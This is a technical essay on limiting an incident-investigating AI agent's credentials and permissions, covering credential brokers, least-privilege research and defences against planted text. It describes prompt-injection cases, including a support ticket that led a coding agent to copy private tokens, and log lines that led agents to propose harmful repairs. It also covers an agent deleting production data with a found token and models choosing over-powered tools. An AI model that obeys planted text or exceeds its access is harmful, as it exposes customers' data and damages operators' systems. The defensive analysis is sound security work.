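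More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still working from a three-month-old backup and rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Railway later recovered the database, with all of its data according to Abdelwahab, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour. That hour must have begun when he stepped in, since Crane had already waited more than a day.

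Crane believed the backups were lost because Railway's documentation says that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab replied that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He didn't specify which copy Railway used, and no outside investigator has confirmed his explanation. At the time, customers could undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

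### Which measures would have stopped which step

At Drift, outsiders took the product's tokens from the place where it kept them, and the chat agent's model played no known part. At PocketOS nobody broke in. The agent could read a file that contained a credential never meant for it. A measure that would have helped one company could therefore have done little for the other:

| Measure | Drift theft | PocketOS deletion |
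|---|---|---|
| Keep credentials out of the model's context and files | No effect, because the thieves took them from Drift's AWS environment | The agent would not have found the token |
| Let a broker attach them to requests | No effect if the thieves broke into the broker | Blocks the deletion if the broker permits only domain changes |
| Bind a token to its holder | Blocks use from elsewhere, unless the thieves also take the holder's key | Little effect if the agent runs on the holder's machine |
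| Let the token expire | Little effect, because the thieves could renew it | Works only if the token expires before the agent finds it |
| Revoke one source at a time | Ended access to Salesforce, but after the export from Cloudflare | Too slow for one request |
| Narrow the permissions | Could have kept old support cases out of reach | A staging-only token would have failed |

An agent that can run commands can search every file and environment variable on its machine, as the one at PocketOS apparently did, so leaving credentials out of its instructions is not enough to keep them from the model. The shop should run its investigating agent on a machine with no other credentials and check this with a scanner such as TruffleHog, which looks for keys in text. Larsen and colleagues recommend TruffleHog to victims, and Cloudflare's logs contain a request from the thieves that carried the tool's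 name. The logs and tickets that the agent reads can also contain credentials, which the shop has to remove separately.

#### Binding a token to its holder

Unlike an ordinary OAuth token, a sender-constrained token works only for a sender who can also prove possession of a particular private key. The identity provider writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. In one standard method, called DPoP, the sender also signs a short statement for every request. If the shop's log platform supported DPoP, the statement for a log search at 14:09 could contain:

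```json
{
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://logs.shop.example/search",
  "iat": 1785506940,
  "jti": "c81f-0427",
  "ath": "hash-of-the-token"
}
```

The first two fields are the type of request and its address, "iat" is the time in seconds since 1970, "jti" identifies this one statement, and "ath" ties the statement to the token. The platform checks the signature against the fingerprint in the token. A thief who copied only the token couldn't sign a new statement, and the platform would reject an old one sent to another address or long after it was signed. But the thief would copy both the token and the private key if they were stored in the same folder, so the key belongs in hardware or, like the GitHub App's key, in a signing vault.

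Restricting the network addresses from which a token works is a cruder way to bind it. The thieves tried a Drift token against a Salesforce instance belonging to Okta, an identity software company. According to Okta's own account, *The Salesloft incident*, the attempts failed because they came from an unauthorised address. Okta's security chief described a "short burst of attempts" to CyberScoop. According to CyberScoop, many companies don't set such restrictions because the work is manual and needs help from every vendor involved.

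The list of allowed addresses also has to be short. The thieves first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce data from an AWS address, so a rule that allowed all of AWS would have let them in. Because they had been inside Drift's AWS environment, they might also have been able to send requests from Drift's own addresses, which even Okta's rule would have accepted.

#### Expiry and revocation

OAuth often combines a short-lived access token with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to get new access tokens. The thieves took both from Drift, so the expiry of an access token wouldn't have kept them out for long. The export from Cloudflare took three minutes and 22 seconds, well within the lifetime of a 15-minute token. Expiry protects better against forgotten credentials like the one at PocketOS, which Abdelwahab describes as a long-lived token. An investigating agent that starts from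 alerts doesn't need a refresh token, because it can get a new credential for each investigation.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Google revoked Drift's separate email tokens after it confirmed their misuse on 28 August. When attackers break into the place that stores all the credentials, a company should revoke every credential without waiting for evidence of misuse in each system. Revoking credentials one system at a time is enough when a single credential leaks.

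How quickly the shop can revoke the agent's access depends on the type of credential. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens centrally by changing the keys that Drift used to identify itself. Customers who had connected other products with API keys had to revoke each key in the product it belonged to. The shop should keep a list of the agent's sources, with the credential each one uses and the steps to revoke it, and test those steps before an emergency. Revoking these credentials did not disable the keys inside the stolen cases, so Cloudflare had to find and replace its 104 tokens separately.

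### One request through a broker

A credential broker is a program that holds the credentials for several sources and adds the right one to each request it permits. The proxy for a log platform is a simple case with one source. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems built on this idea. MiniScope forwards requests within a session without showing the agent a reusable credential. In SUDP, a person approves an exact description of an operation, and a custodian holding the credentials carries out only the operation that matches it.

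Suppose the shop runs a broker on a separate machine, and at 14:09 the agent wants checkout's error lines:

1. When the alert arrived at 14:07, the shop's alert system opened an investigation in the broker, with a list of permitted sources and an end time of 15:07. The agent received a credential that works only with the broker, only from its own machine and only until then.
2. The agent asks the broker to search checkout's logs from 13:50 to 14:09. The request contains no credential for the log platform.
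3. The broker checks who sent the request, whether the investigation is still open, and whether it permits a search of these logs.
4. The broker obtains a short-lived token for the agent's read-only role on the log platform. It attaches the token and sends the request to the platform's address, which an administrator has fixed in advance.
5. The platform checks the token against the role, records the request in its source log and returns the error lines.
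6. The broker passes the lines to the agent without the token. It records the request, the decision and the investigation number.

The address in step 4 is fixed so that the agent can't have the broker send the token to a stranger's server. The broker also shouldn't forward the token when redirected to another address, or return an error message that contains the token.

If the agent followed an instruction planted in a log and requested the database password stored in the cluster, the broker would refuse, because no investigation permits that request. But if the instruction led the agent to search checkout's logs for delivery addresses, the broker would allow it as an ordinary log search.

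The PocketOS incident shows why the check in step 3 is necessary. A broker that attached the account-wide token to any request for Railway would have kept the token out of the agent's files but still let the agent delete the volume. A stricter broker would also have failed if the old token had stayed in its original file, because the agent could have used it to contact Railway directly. When the shop moves a credential into the broker, it should therefore issue a new credential and revoke the old one.

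### The place where all access meets

The broker can get into every source, so someone who takes it over gains the agent's permissions in all of them. Drift had similar access to the systems its customers had connected to it.

A later attack on Railway, separate from the PocketOS deletion, shows how such access can spread inside one company. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker partly escaped from an isolated build in October 2026 and read a credential on the machine that ran it. Railway had meant this credential only for build work, but an internal system that scheduled builds also accepted it. That system's stored histories contained secrets that customers had passed to their builds. The attacker decrypted customer variables from at most 1.85 percent of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway invalidated every user session and token.

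The histories also held GitHub App tokens, each with read-only access to one repository. Those tokens soon expire, but a database password in the same history works until someone changes it. The shop's broker should therefore never record the credentials it attaches, and each source should accept only the credential meant for it.

In *Overcoming the biggest blocker to AI production*, a TechRadar opinion piece, Ev Kontsevoy argues that a single system should set the policy for people, machines and agents, because separate systems make intruders harder to notice. Kontsevoy runs Teleport, which has a commercial interest in the question. He also wants to abolish permanent keys and passwords, which would reduce the danger of centralising access. If the broker requests short-lived credentials from AWS, GitHub and Kubernetes and stores none, a thief who copies its disk gets little that still works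 the next day. But an intruder who stays in control of the broker can keep requesting new credentials until the organisation cuts off the broker's access.

The shop can limit the damage by giving the broker only the read-only roles that investigations need, and no route to the order database. Payroll could have a separate broker, but the shop would then have another system to maintain. The source logs should go to storage that the broker can't change, so that someone can compare them with the broker's record. If a log search appeared in the platform's record but not in the broker's, somebody would have used the credential elsewhere or altered the broker's record.

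The broker can also fail during an outage, when the shop needs it most. If it ran in the same cluster as checkout, a fault there could stop both checkout and the investigation. It should run somewhere else, and engineers should keep their own access to the sources. Otherwise somebody will be tempted to paste an administrator key into the agent's conversation to restart the investigation.

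## Experiments with permissions fitted to the task

The shop's broker opens each investigation with a list of permitted sources, and somebody has to decide what goes on that list. A fixed role would be simplest, but it has to cover every fault the agent might face. If faults 1 to n require the permissions P₁ to Pₙ, the role must contain

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

although the fault that occurs requires only one of these sets. Such surpluses are common outside AI too. Parkinson and colleagues cite a Microsoft analysis from 2023 in which identities across several clouds used only 1 percent of their permissions.

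Some researchers have tried to get the model to choose less powerful tools for each task, while others enforce narrower limits outside the model. For an agent that investigates incidents, the difficulty is to limit access without hiding the cause of the fault.

### Models often choose more power than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues gave eleven language models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any one of which could complete it. Three had ordinary permissions, and three had more power than the task needed. In one example, a user wants to return a production service from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.0. The agent can start a rollback through the deployment pipeline or use a command that bypasses the usual controls.

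The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error that had nothing to do with permissions. A second call to the same tool would have worked, and the powerful tools always worked on the first call. The agent had five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models chose too much power in more than 30 percent of the tasks. The rates ranged from 2.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Rates for infrastructure tasks were among the highest. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose too much power in 46.4 percent of them, compared with 31.8 percent overall. Yang and colleagues suspect that models treat powerful commands as a normal response when debugging something like a Kubernetes pod.

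Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. This matters for an investigating agent because it works during outages, when its own tools are more likely to fail.

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to reduce over-privileged choices. After Qwen2.5-7B learned to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent of tasks.

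### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues cite this study as a reason to show the agent what its choices cost. Under their proposal, elastic least privilege, the agent starts with a small set of permissions, the baseline B, and can ask for more up to an envelope V that its owner has set. Its permissions at time t, Hₜ, always satisfy

B ⊆ Hₜ ⊆ V

Each additional permission is a lease that expires automatically. While the agent holds the lease, it uses up a budget that refills slowly. If the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline permissions.

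The agent's planner receives information on how much of the budget each added tool would use and how much its unused permissions take up. It can return a permission early to save budget. If a request fails, the planner gets the reason and information on whether an alternative that uses less of the budget exists.

The price depends on the power of the permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. A multiplier rises as the session comes closer to combining untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. If φ is the share of these three that the session already has, the multiplier is

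s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The session cannot gain the third property, however large its budget. It keeps the properties it already has after a lease ends, because what the agent read stays in its context.

Checkout's logs contain strangers' text and customers' addresses, so an agent that has read them has two of the three properties, and s is 3. Reading the order database's metrics then uses 3 units a minute. In the paper's sample settings, the budget holds 600 units and regains 5 a minute, so this read alone never exhausts it. A misled agent that held ten such read permissions would use 30 units a minute and run out after 24 minutes, or sooner with the extra units charged for repeated requests. This limits theft only weakly, since the thieves in the Drift case exported Cloudflare's support cases in under four minutes. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure rather than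 harm.

The rule about combinations is stricter and would be awkward for the shop. After reading unmasked logs, the agent could no longer write its findings to a ticket, because that is a change and might leak the data. The shop would have to mask the addresses first or have the owner approve an exception for each ticket.

Parkinson and colleagues set out a design but measured none of this. Their worked example is a simulation, and they chose its settings to make the behaviour visible.

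### Telling the agent how powerful its tools are

A later experiment tested the visible prices, though without a budget or any enforcement. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the 544 tasks on eight models. In some runs, each tool's description ended with a label such as "write, cost 3/10". In others, the model received an instruction to use the least power necessary and to retry a failed tool, or others at the same level, before moving up. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, improved the most:

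| What the model received | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the early use of powerful tools but hardly changed how often the model eventually used one. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then switched to a powerful tool, although a retry would have worked. The "too early" column uses the original study's measure, which leaves out such cases. For Kimi K2.5, the two measures were even further apart, at 18.0 and 87.3 percent. The original figure of six models above 30 percent therefore understates how often models use powerful tools they don't need.

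A cautious model can instead fail by giving up too early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without the extra instruction it usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure, so it completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks. With the instruction, it completed 32 percent. At the shop, stopping early would be safe but would leave the engineer without a diagnosis.

The shop can add labels and an instruction with very little effort, but it can't rely on them. Even with both, Qwen3.5-397B used an unnecessarily powerful tool in about two out of five tasks. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues also conclude that enforcement outside the model is still necessary.

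### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) puts a program between the agent and the services it uses. The agent submits its plan, and the program calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan. It prompts the user to grant any that are missing, then checks every call against what the user has granted.

MiniScope takes its permissions from OAuth scopes and treats a scope that allows more tool calls as more sensitive. In simplified form, it solves

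minimise Σ cₛxₛ, so that every planned call has at least one scope with xₛ = 1 that allows it

where cₛ is the sensitivity of scope s, and xₛ is 1 if the agent gets that scope and 0 if it doesn't. If one scope covers a database's metrics and another covers both metrics and rows, an agent that plans to read the number of connections gets the first.

MiniScope's result can only be as narrow as the scopes a service offers. If the log platform has a single scope for all searches, MiniScope can't restrict the agent to checkout's logs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) says there may also be no single smallest set of permissions, and that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this. For example, ten minutes of every team's logs and two hours of checkout's logs are both modest requests, but neither contains the other, so a person has to decide which is less intrusive.

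The larger problem during an outage is that MiniScope's calculation requires a list of the calls the agent will make, and an investigating agent knows only the next one or two. It would have to submit a new plan after each discovery, and each plan could lead to another question for the user.

### Progent: rules that tighten automatically

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines limits as rules about tools and their arguments. A rule for the shop could allow a log search only if it covers the checkout service and a period of at most 30 minutes. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

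A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. After a tool call, the model decides whether the rules need an update, still without seeing the result. If they do, it reads the result and drafts new rules. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then compares the calls that the new rules P′ allow with those that the old rules P allow:

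A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent checks whether an update only removes permissions and, if so, applies it without approval. Reducing the log search from 30 to 15 minutes would pass, but extending it to 60 would require approval. A planted instruction might lead the model to draft looser rules, but they can't take effect without approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules and that manipulated tool results may loosen those rules during an update. The solver detects the loosening but can't determine whether the task requires it. That decision is left to the approval step, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a setting that accepts every update.

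| | MiniScope | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Requests written by a language model for ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom | AgentDojo (banking, Slack, travel and office tasks) and ASB (ten agent scenarios) |
| Successful attacks | Not among its three measures | From 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB |
| Useful work lost | Not among its three measures | Little or none |
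| Delay added | 1 to 7% | Not among the main measures |
| Need for approval | 18 to 60% in a simulation of three months of Gmail use | 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo |

Progent reduced successful attacks by about 97 percent on AgentDojo and 94 percent on ASB, even though the approver in these tests accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 2.5 percent when the initial rules stayed fixed for the whole task, and zero when a person reviewed every expansion.

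Progent probably adds a longer delay than MiniScope because it needs additional calls to a language model. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model chose the permissions. It took orders of magnitude longer than their own method and cost about 6 cents per request.

Progent's result on AgentDojo is also limited evidence about restricting reads. Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive read-only tools throughout, because agents often need them to plan. The test therefore mostly shows that Progent can stop harmful actions, such as sending an email to a stranger. The shop's agent only reads, and the test leaves open which reads to allow.

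### One escalation in the checkout incident

The shop can combine parts of these designs in its broker. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, MCP also recommends starting with a minimal scope and requesting more when necessary. When the alert arrives at 14:07, the broker gives the agent only checkout's logs from 13:37 to 14:07.

At 14:09 the agent finds repeated timeouts from requests waiting for a connection to the order database. The logs don't show whether the database is down, slow or out of connections, so the agent sends the broker this request:

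```json
{
  "investigation": "checkout-1407",
  "action": "metrics.read",
  "resource": "orders-db",
  "metrics": ["connections", "connection_limit"],
  "from": "13:37",
  "to": "14:09",
  "lease_minutes": 15,
  "reason": "Checkout times out waiting for orders-db"
}
```

The broker grants the agent access under a rule that the shop's platform team wrote before the incident. While an investigation is open, the agent may read the metrics of any system that the service depends on, for at most 15 minutes at a time. The broker looks up checkout's dependencies in the shop's service map. It records the agent's reason for the request but doesn't use that reason in the decision, because a planted log line could have influenced it.

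The metrics show connections rising from 13:58 until they reach the limit. The agent now has grounds to ask what changed at 13:58, and a second rule gives it checkout's deployment history. Other requests would go differently:

| Request | Decision | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Order database's connection metrics | Granted for 15 minutes | Broker, under the platform team's rule |
| Checkout's deployment history | Granted for 15 minutes | Broker, under the platform team's rule |
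| Payment service's logs | Waits for approval | Engineer on call |
| Rows in the order database | Refused | Broker; the engineer can't override it |

The last row matters most if the agent or the engineer makes a mistake. The order records are outside the envelope, so the broker has no credential that could read them. If a fault depended on the contents of an order, an engineer would examine that order under their own account.

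A failed call should not be a reason to grant more access. If the metrics service returns a temporary error, the broker should retry the same query, because models in the 544-task study readily escalated after such errors.

The permission also has to end. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from limiting the permission left over after use, and a system can do one without the other. At 14:24 the broker withdraws access to the metrics even if the investigation continues.

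Approvals can become outdated in the same way. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives the agent's authority a version number, and the system rejects any action approved under an older version. If an engineer approved a search of the payment logs and someone then closed the investigation, the system would reject the search if it was still in a queue. Shajari tested this only with a simulated trading system.

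Permission for the repair can be even narrower. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose in *PAuth* to authorize only the specific operations a task implies, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob instead of transfers in general. This method would suit a rollback of checkout to one named version, but it suits the investigation poorly because an alert doesn't imply any particular list of reads.

### Misled requests and habitual approval

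A misled agent can still request more access than it needs. If someone planted a line in the logs about a timeout in the payroll database, the agent might request payroll's metrics. The broker would refuse because checkout doesn't depend on payroll. If the line were about the order database instead, the broker would grant the request, but the agent would receive only connection counts. Automatic rules are therefore reasonable for data that would do little harm if exposed. They are much riskier for logs, which might contain customers' addresses.

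Sending every request to a person is a poor alternative. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who has approved nine sensible requests in a row is unlikely to check the tenth closely, especially during an outage that stops customers from paying.

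The shop can make approvals more meaningful by asking for fewer. Parkinson and colleagues suggest combining related requests into one and explaining it with facts the broker already has instead of the agent's account, which an attacker may have influenced. A single prompt that reads "The agent investigating checkout requests the logs of 22 services" would stand out in a way that 22 separate prompts might not.

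### Measuring the limits on real outages

The test sets leave out much of what makes an outage difficult. A weaker tool was sufficient in all 544 tasks, but during an outage nobody may know which tool will be. Human reviewers also discarded tasks where it was unclear which tools had more privilege. AgentDojo and the MiniScope requests cover mostly office work. None of these experiments shows how often a narrower permission would have kept an agent from finding the cause of a real fault.

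Surapani and colleagues propose measures that go beyond the share of attacks stopped. The shop could apply them to its broker like this:

| Measure | What the shop could count |
|---|---|
| Attack prevention | Planted instructions that led to data or actions outside the investigation |
| False denials | Refused requests that the diagnosis needed |
| Burden on users | Approval requests per incident, and the time people took to answer |
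| Delay | Additional minutes from the alert to a correct diagnosis |
| Work with existing access systems | Sources that enforce the narrow limit themselves |
| Preservation of audit evidence | Reads that someone can trace from the source log to a grant and an investigation |

The shop could replay old incidents with known causes, once with a fixed role and once with the broker's rules. It has to measure both attacks stopped and incidents diagnosed in the same runs, because a broker that refused every request would stop every attack but also prevent every diagnosis.

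Parkinson and colleagues also suggest measuring how much elevated permission an agent holds and for how long. Their measure leaves out baseline permissions, so a company could improve its score by moving permissions into the baseline. Counting the minutes of access to every source, including those in the baseline, avoids this. A fixed role that covers ten sources for an hour amounts to 600 source-minutes, while the hour of log access and two 15-minute leases in the checkout incident amount to 90.

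A few successful replays wouldn't prove that the limits are wide enough. If the broker refused nothing important in 30 replayed incidents, the true share of incidents with a harmful refusal could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Engineers would therefore still need the agent's list of refused requests.

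## Text written by outsiders: the Supabase demonstration and the study of manipulated logs

A broker can refuse a request that an investigation doesn't need, but it can't detect whether the agent makes a permitted request because of the fault or because of text an outsider wrote in a log. In 2025, two groups of researchers tested the effects of such text. One used a support ticket to get private data out of a database, and the other used failed web requests to make agents recommend harmful repairs.

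### A support ticket that reached a private table

Supabase hosts databases for websites and apps, and its MCP server lets coding agents query them. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) quotes a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis. A developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions for the agent written by an attacker posing as a customer. Following those instructions, the agent reads a private table called "integration_tokens" and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read.

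The attacker didn't need a stolen password, because customers could write tickets and the developer's agent could read both tables and write to the ticket. According to Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, the attacker could delete the message after copying the tokens.

Supabase's databases can use row-level security, a set of rules on which rows of a table an identity may see or change. A rule for the support messages could look like this:

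```sql
alter table support_messages enable row level security;

create policy "customers read their own messages"
on support_messages for select
using (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

The last line compares the customer number in each row with the signed-in customer's number. If a customer asks for every message, the database returns only that customer's own messages.

The agent in the demonstration connected with a key for "service_role", an identity that is exempt from these rules. Such a key suits a server program that has to process every customer's data. The key let the agent read every row, and stricter rules would not have prevented this.

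Removing the exemption might not have been enough either. If the agent had used the developer's own identity, and the rules let developers read the tokens, it could still have copied them into the ticket. The agent needed an identity that could read tickets but not the tokens. The developer of Tansive, an early-stage tool, describes a similar arrangement, in which a support engineer's agent may use only the ticket tables, while an operations engineer's agent may read the tokens but not the customers' messages. The developer notes that ordinary database roles could enforce the same limits.

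### What Supabase changed

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase disputes part of the criticism. It says it knows of no customer that has lost data through MCP and denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, but concedes that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Both descriptions of the rules are accurate, because the database enforced them for ordinary identities but the agent used an identity they don't restrict.

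Supabase had already added safeguards by the time the demonstration became widely known. In a July 2025 Hacker News discussion, one of its engineers said that the documentation now encouraged read-only access and that the server put a warning around query results, telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. The engineer reported that the published attacks then stopped working, even on less capable models, but said these measures were mitigations and the underlying problem remained unsolved.

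Supabase's existing and planned measures address different parts of the failure:

| Measure | What it prevents or limits | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Writing the tokens into the ticket | Reading the tokens and sending them out through another tool |
| Access to one project | Reading other projects' databases | Reading tickets and tokens in the same project |
| Selected groups of tools | Using tools the task doesn't need | Reading both tables with the same database tool |
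| Warnings around query results | Some attempts to mislead the model | Attempts the model still follows |
| Approval of each tool call | A query that the developer recognises as wrong | A query that a tired developer approves |
| Connection that follows existing permissions, planned in 2025 | Use of an identity exempt from the rules | Misuse of whatever the rules allow |
| Finer access tokens, planned in 2025 | Access to the private table, if the token excludes it | Misuse of the remaining data |

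Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration at its last step, but it has to be enforced in the database as well as in the MCP server. Datadog Security Labs found a different database MCP server whose read-only mode a request could escape. Such a flaw doesn't let the agent write if its database role has no write permission.

Tiny Core Studios' *Supabase MCP Puts Agent Permissions In The Product Surface* (May 2026) still lists read-only mode, project limits and control over groups of tools as the main safeguards. Marquez (2026), in *Supabase MCP Server*, recommends signing in through OAuth to keep a secret out of the configuration file, and also warns about the key that ignores row-level security. OAuth protects the credential from theft, which the attack in the demonstration did not require.

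Supabase's main advice is to connect an agent to test databases or anonymised copies, never to production data. A developer building an app can usually follow this, but the shop can't at 14:07 because its test database has plenty of free connections and no trace of the fault.

### False causes in the logs

In August 2025, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that someone with no account on a system could use its telemetry to mislead the agent that maintains it. Telemetry is the operations term for logs, metrics and traces (records of a request's path through several services), and "AIOps" means the use of AI in IT operations.

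An outsider can cause a company's software to write new lines in its logs, though they can't edit the logs directly. When a request fails, programs often record what the visitor sent to help engineers find the fault. The line may include the requested web address, a username that doesn't exist, or the user-agent, a field in which a browser identifies itself. The visitor controls all of this text. Many failed requests can also trigger the alert that starts the agent.

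In the study's attack, the planted text gives a false explanation for the errors and a repair that sounds reasonable but weakens the system. The agent adopts the attacker's answer while continuing its real task of finding and fixing a fault. This differs from injections that contain orders to ignore the model's instructions.

Pasquini and colleagues tested three demonstration applications, two types of agent, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials:

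| Condition | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All trials | 90% |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Repair: return to a version with known flaws | 93% |
| Repair: add an untrusted source of software | 88% |
| Repair: weaken a security setting | 88% |

The paper separately counts 20 failed runs, which would make the overall rate 89 percent. Another language model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

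An attack in this study succeeded if the agent proposed the harmful repair, so an engineer could still reject it. But the agents sometimes added true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, and an engineer who recognised those details might trust the diagnosis more. The harmful repair that worked best was a rollback to an earlier version. It is also the most worrying one for the shop, where a rollback is an ordinary response to a bad release.

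The hotel application recorded only the web addresses of requests, and their encoding garbled the planted text. The attack still succeeded in most trials, so an attacker doesn't need a field meant for free text. Even without an alert, the agent proposed the harmful repair in 11 of 15 runs when it checked the system on a schedule.

Conventional injection was much less effective. The researchers tried ten well-known phrases in the setting that was easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the attempt as malicious in 53.6 percent of those runs and ignored it in most of the others. A vendor that tests only with such phrases could therefore conclude that its agent is safe even if the agent would accept a false diagnosis.

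GPT-4.1 resisted the attack more often than the older GPT-4o. Newer models may resist it better still, but the study tested none, so it can't show by how much. The study's attacker also didn't adapt to the agent's behaviour, so better resistance to these particular texts might not last. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) repeats the study's warning that an adversary can write to telemetry, and cites the study's method of cleaning telemetry as a defence.

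### Replacing outsiders' text with placeholders

The study's defence, AIOpsShield, removes the text that outsiders control before the agent sees it. A company first sends its own application test requests with a harmless marker word in every field a visitor could fill. It then searches the telemetry for the marker, which shows where visitors' text appears. A language model drafts a pattern for each type of log line, and the program uses these patterns to replace the untrusted fields. At the shop, one line could change like this:

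```
Before: 14:06:12 ERROR checkout timeout waiting for orders-db
        user_agent="[text chosen by the visitor]"

After:  14:06:12 ERROR checkout timeout waiting for orders-db
        user_agent="UserAgent-17"
```

The same original value always gets the same placeholder. If every failed request contained "UserAgent-17", the agent could report that one browser was involved without knowing which. An engineer could look up the value in the original log, which the program leaves unchanged. Masking, by contrast, hides secrets and personal data, which may appear in fields that outsiders can't write to.

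Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. They also gave an agent 12 ordinary faults, three times each with the defence and three times without. It completed 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two kinds of fault, wrong network ports and missing database users, and the agent never solved five of the 12 tasks. A fault caused by a visitor's input would be a harder test. For example, if checkout failed only for names with an apostrophe, placeholders would hide the apostrophe from the agent.

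The patterns can also become outdated. The release at 13:58 might have added a new error message that includes the delivery note, and a pattern written in the morning wouldn't cover it. To be safe, the program could withhold lines that match no known pattern and report how many it withheld to the agent. The shop could run the marker test before each release, so that new messages aren't withheld when the agent needs them.

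### Why separate sources become dangerous together

Elastic least privilege keeps a session from combining private data, text written by outsiders and a way to send data out. Willison calls this a "lethal trifecta", and Supabase's server provided all three. More often, an agent gets them from different tools, each of which may look harmless to the person who approves it.

The agent is exposed whenever its connections together give it private data, text written by outsiders, and a way to send data out, even if no single one provides them all. Someone who reviews each connection separately may miss this by looking only for a single connection with all three.

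At the shop, the risk is spread across ordinary connections:

| Connection | Private data | Outsiders' text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout's logs | Delivery addresses | User-agents, delivery notes | None |
| Cloud settings | Passwords that developers left there | Usually none | None |
| Deployment history | Usually little | None, if only employees write it | None |
| Support tickets | Customers' complaints | Messages from customers | Replies that customers can read |

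Suppose a visitor writes an instruction into the user-agent field of a web request and opens a support ticket. When the agent reads the log, it follows the instruction and posts other customers' addresses to that ticket. The log platform receives a permitted search and the ticket system receives a permitted reply, so neither can detect the leak from its own request alone.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who delegated authority from a record of where information came from. A permission check normally uses only the first. In the ticket example, the shop would also need to know that the reply contains log data and that an outsider's text may have prompted it. This is hard to track through a language model, because the model can rephrase an address or combine it with other data. It's easier to design the agent without one of the three properties.

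### Separating reading from acting

In the same Hacker News discussion, a commenter proposed using one model context to read tickets and another to query the database, with ordinary code between them. Supabase also suggests CaMeL, a research design that separates a model that handles untrusted data from one that controls actions.

The shop could give the log lines to a reader, a model without tools, and let it return only a few fixed fields:

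```json
{
  "service": "checkout",
  "error_type": "database_timeout",
  "first_seen": "14:05"
}
```

A program checks that the error type is on a list and that the time is valid before it passes them to the investigating agent. If the model that reads the logs could return a free summary, it might include the planted instruction. Fixed fields prevent that, though planted text could still make the model choose the wrong error type. Ordinary code should therefore count errors and extract times wherever possible. The disadvantage of a fixed list is that an unfamiliar error becomes "other", and an engineer has to read the original line.

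If the agent has to read the log lines itself, it should have no way to send data out while it does. That means no tickets or email, and also no web fetching or chat. A tool that fetches web pages can leak data in the address it requests, and a chat message can leak data through a link or image that somebody's browser opens. Because what the agent has read stays in its context, the organization should start a new context for the report and pass only checked findings to it.

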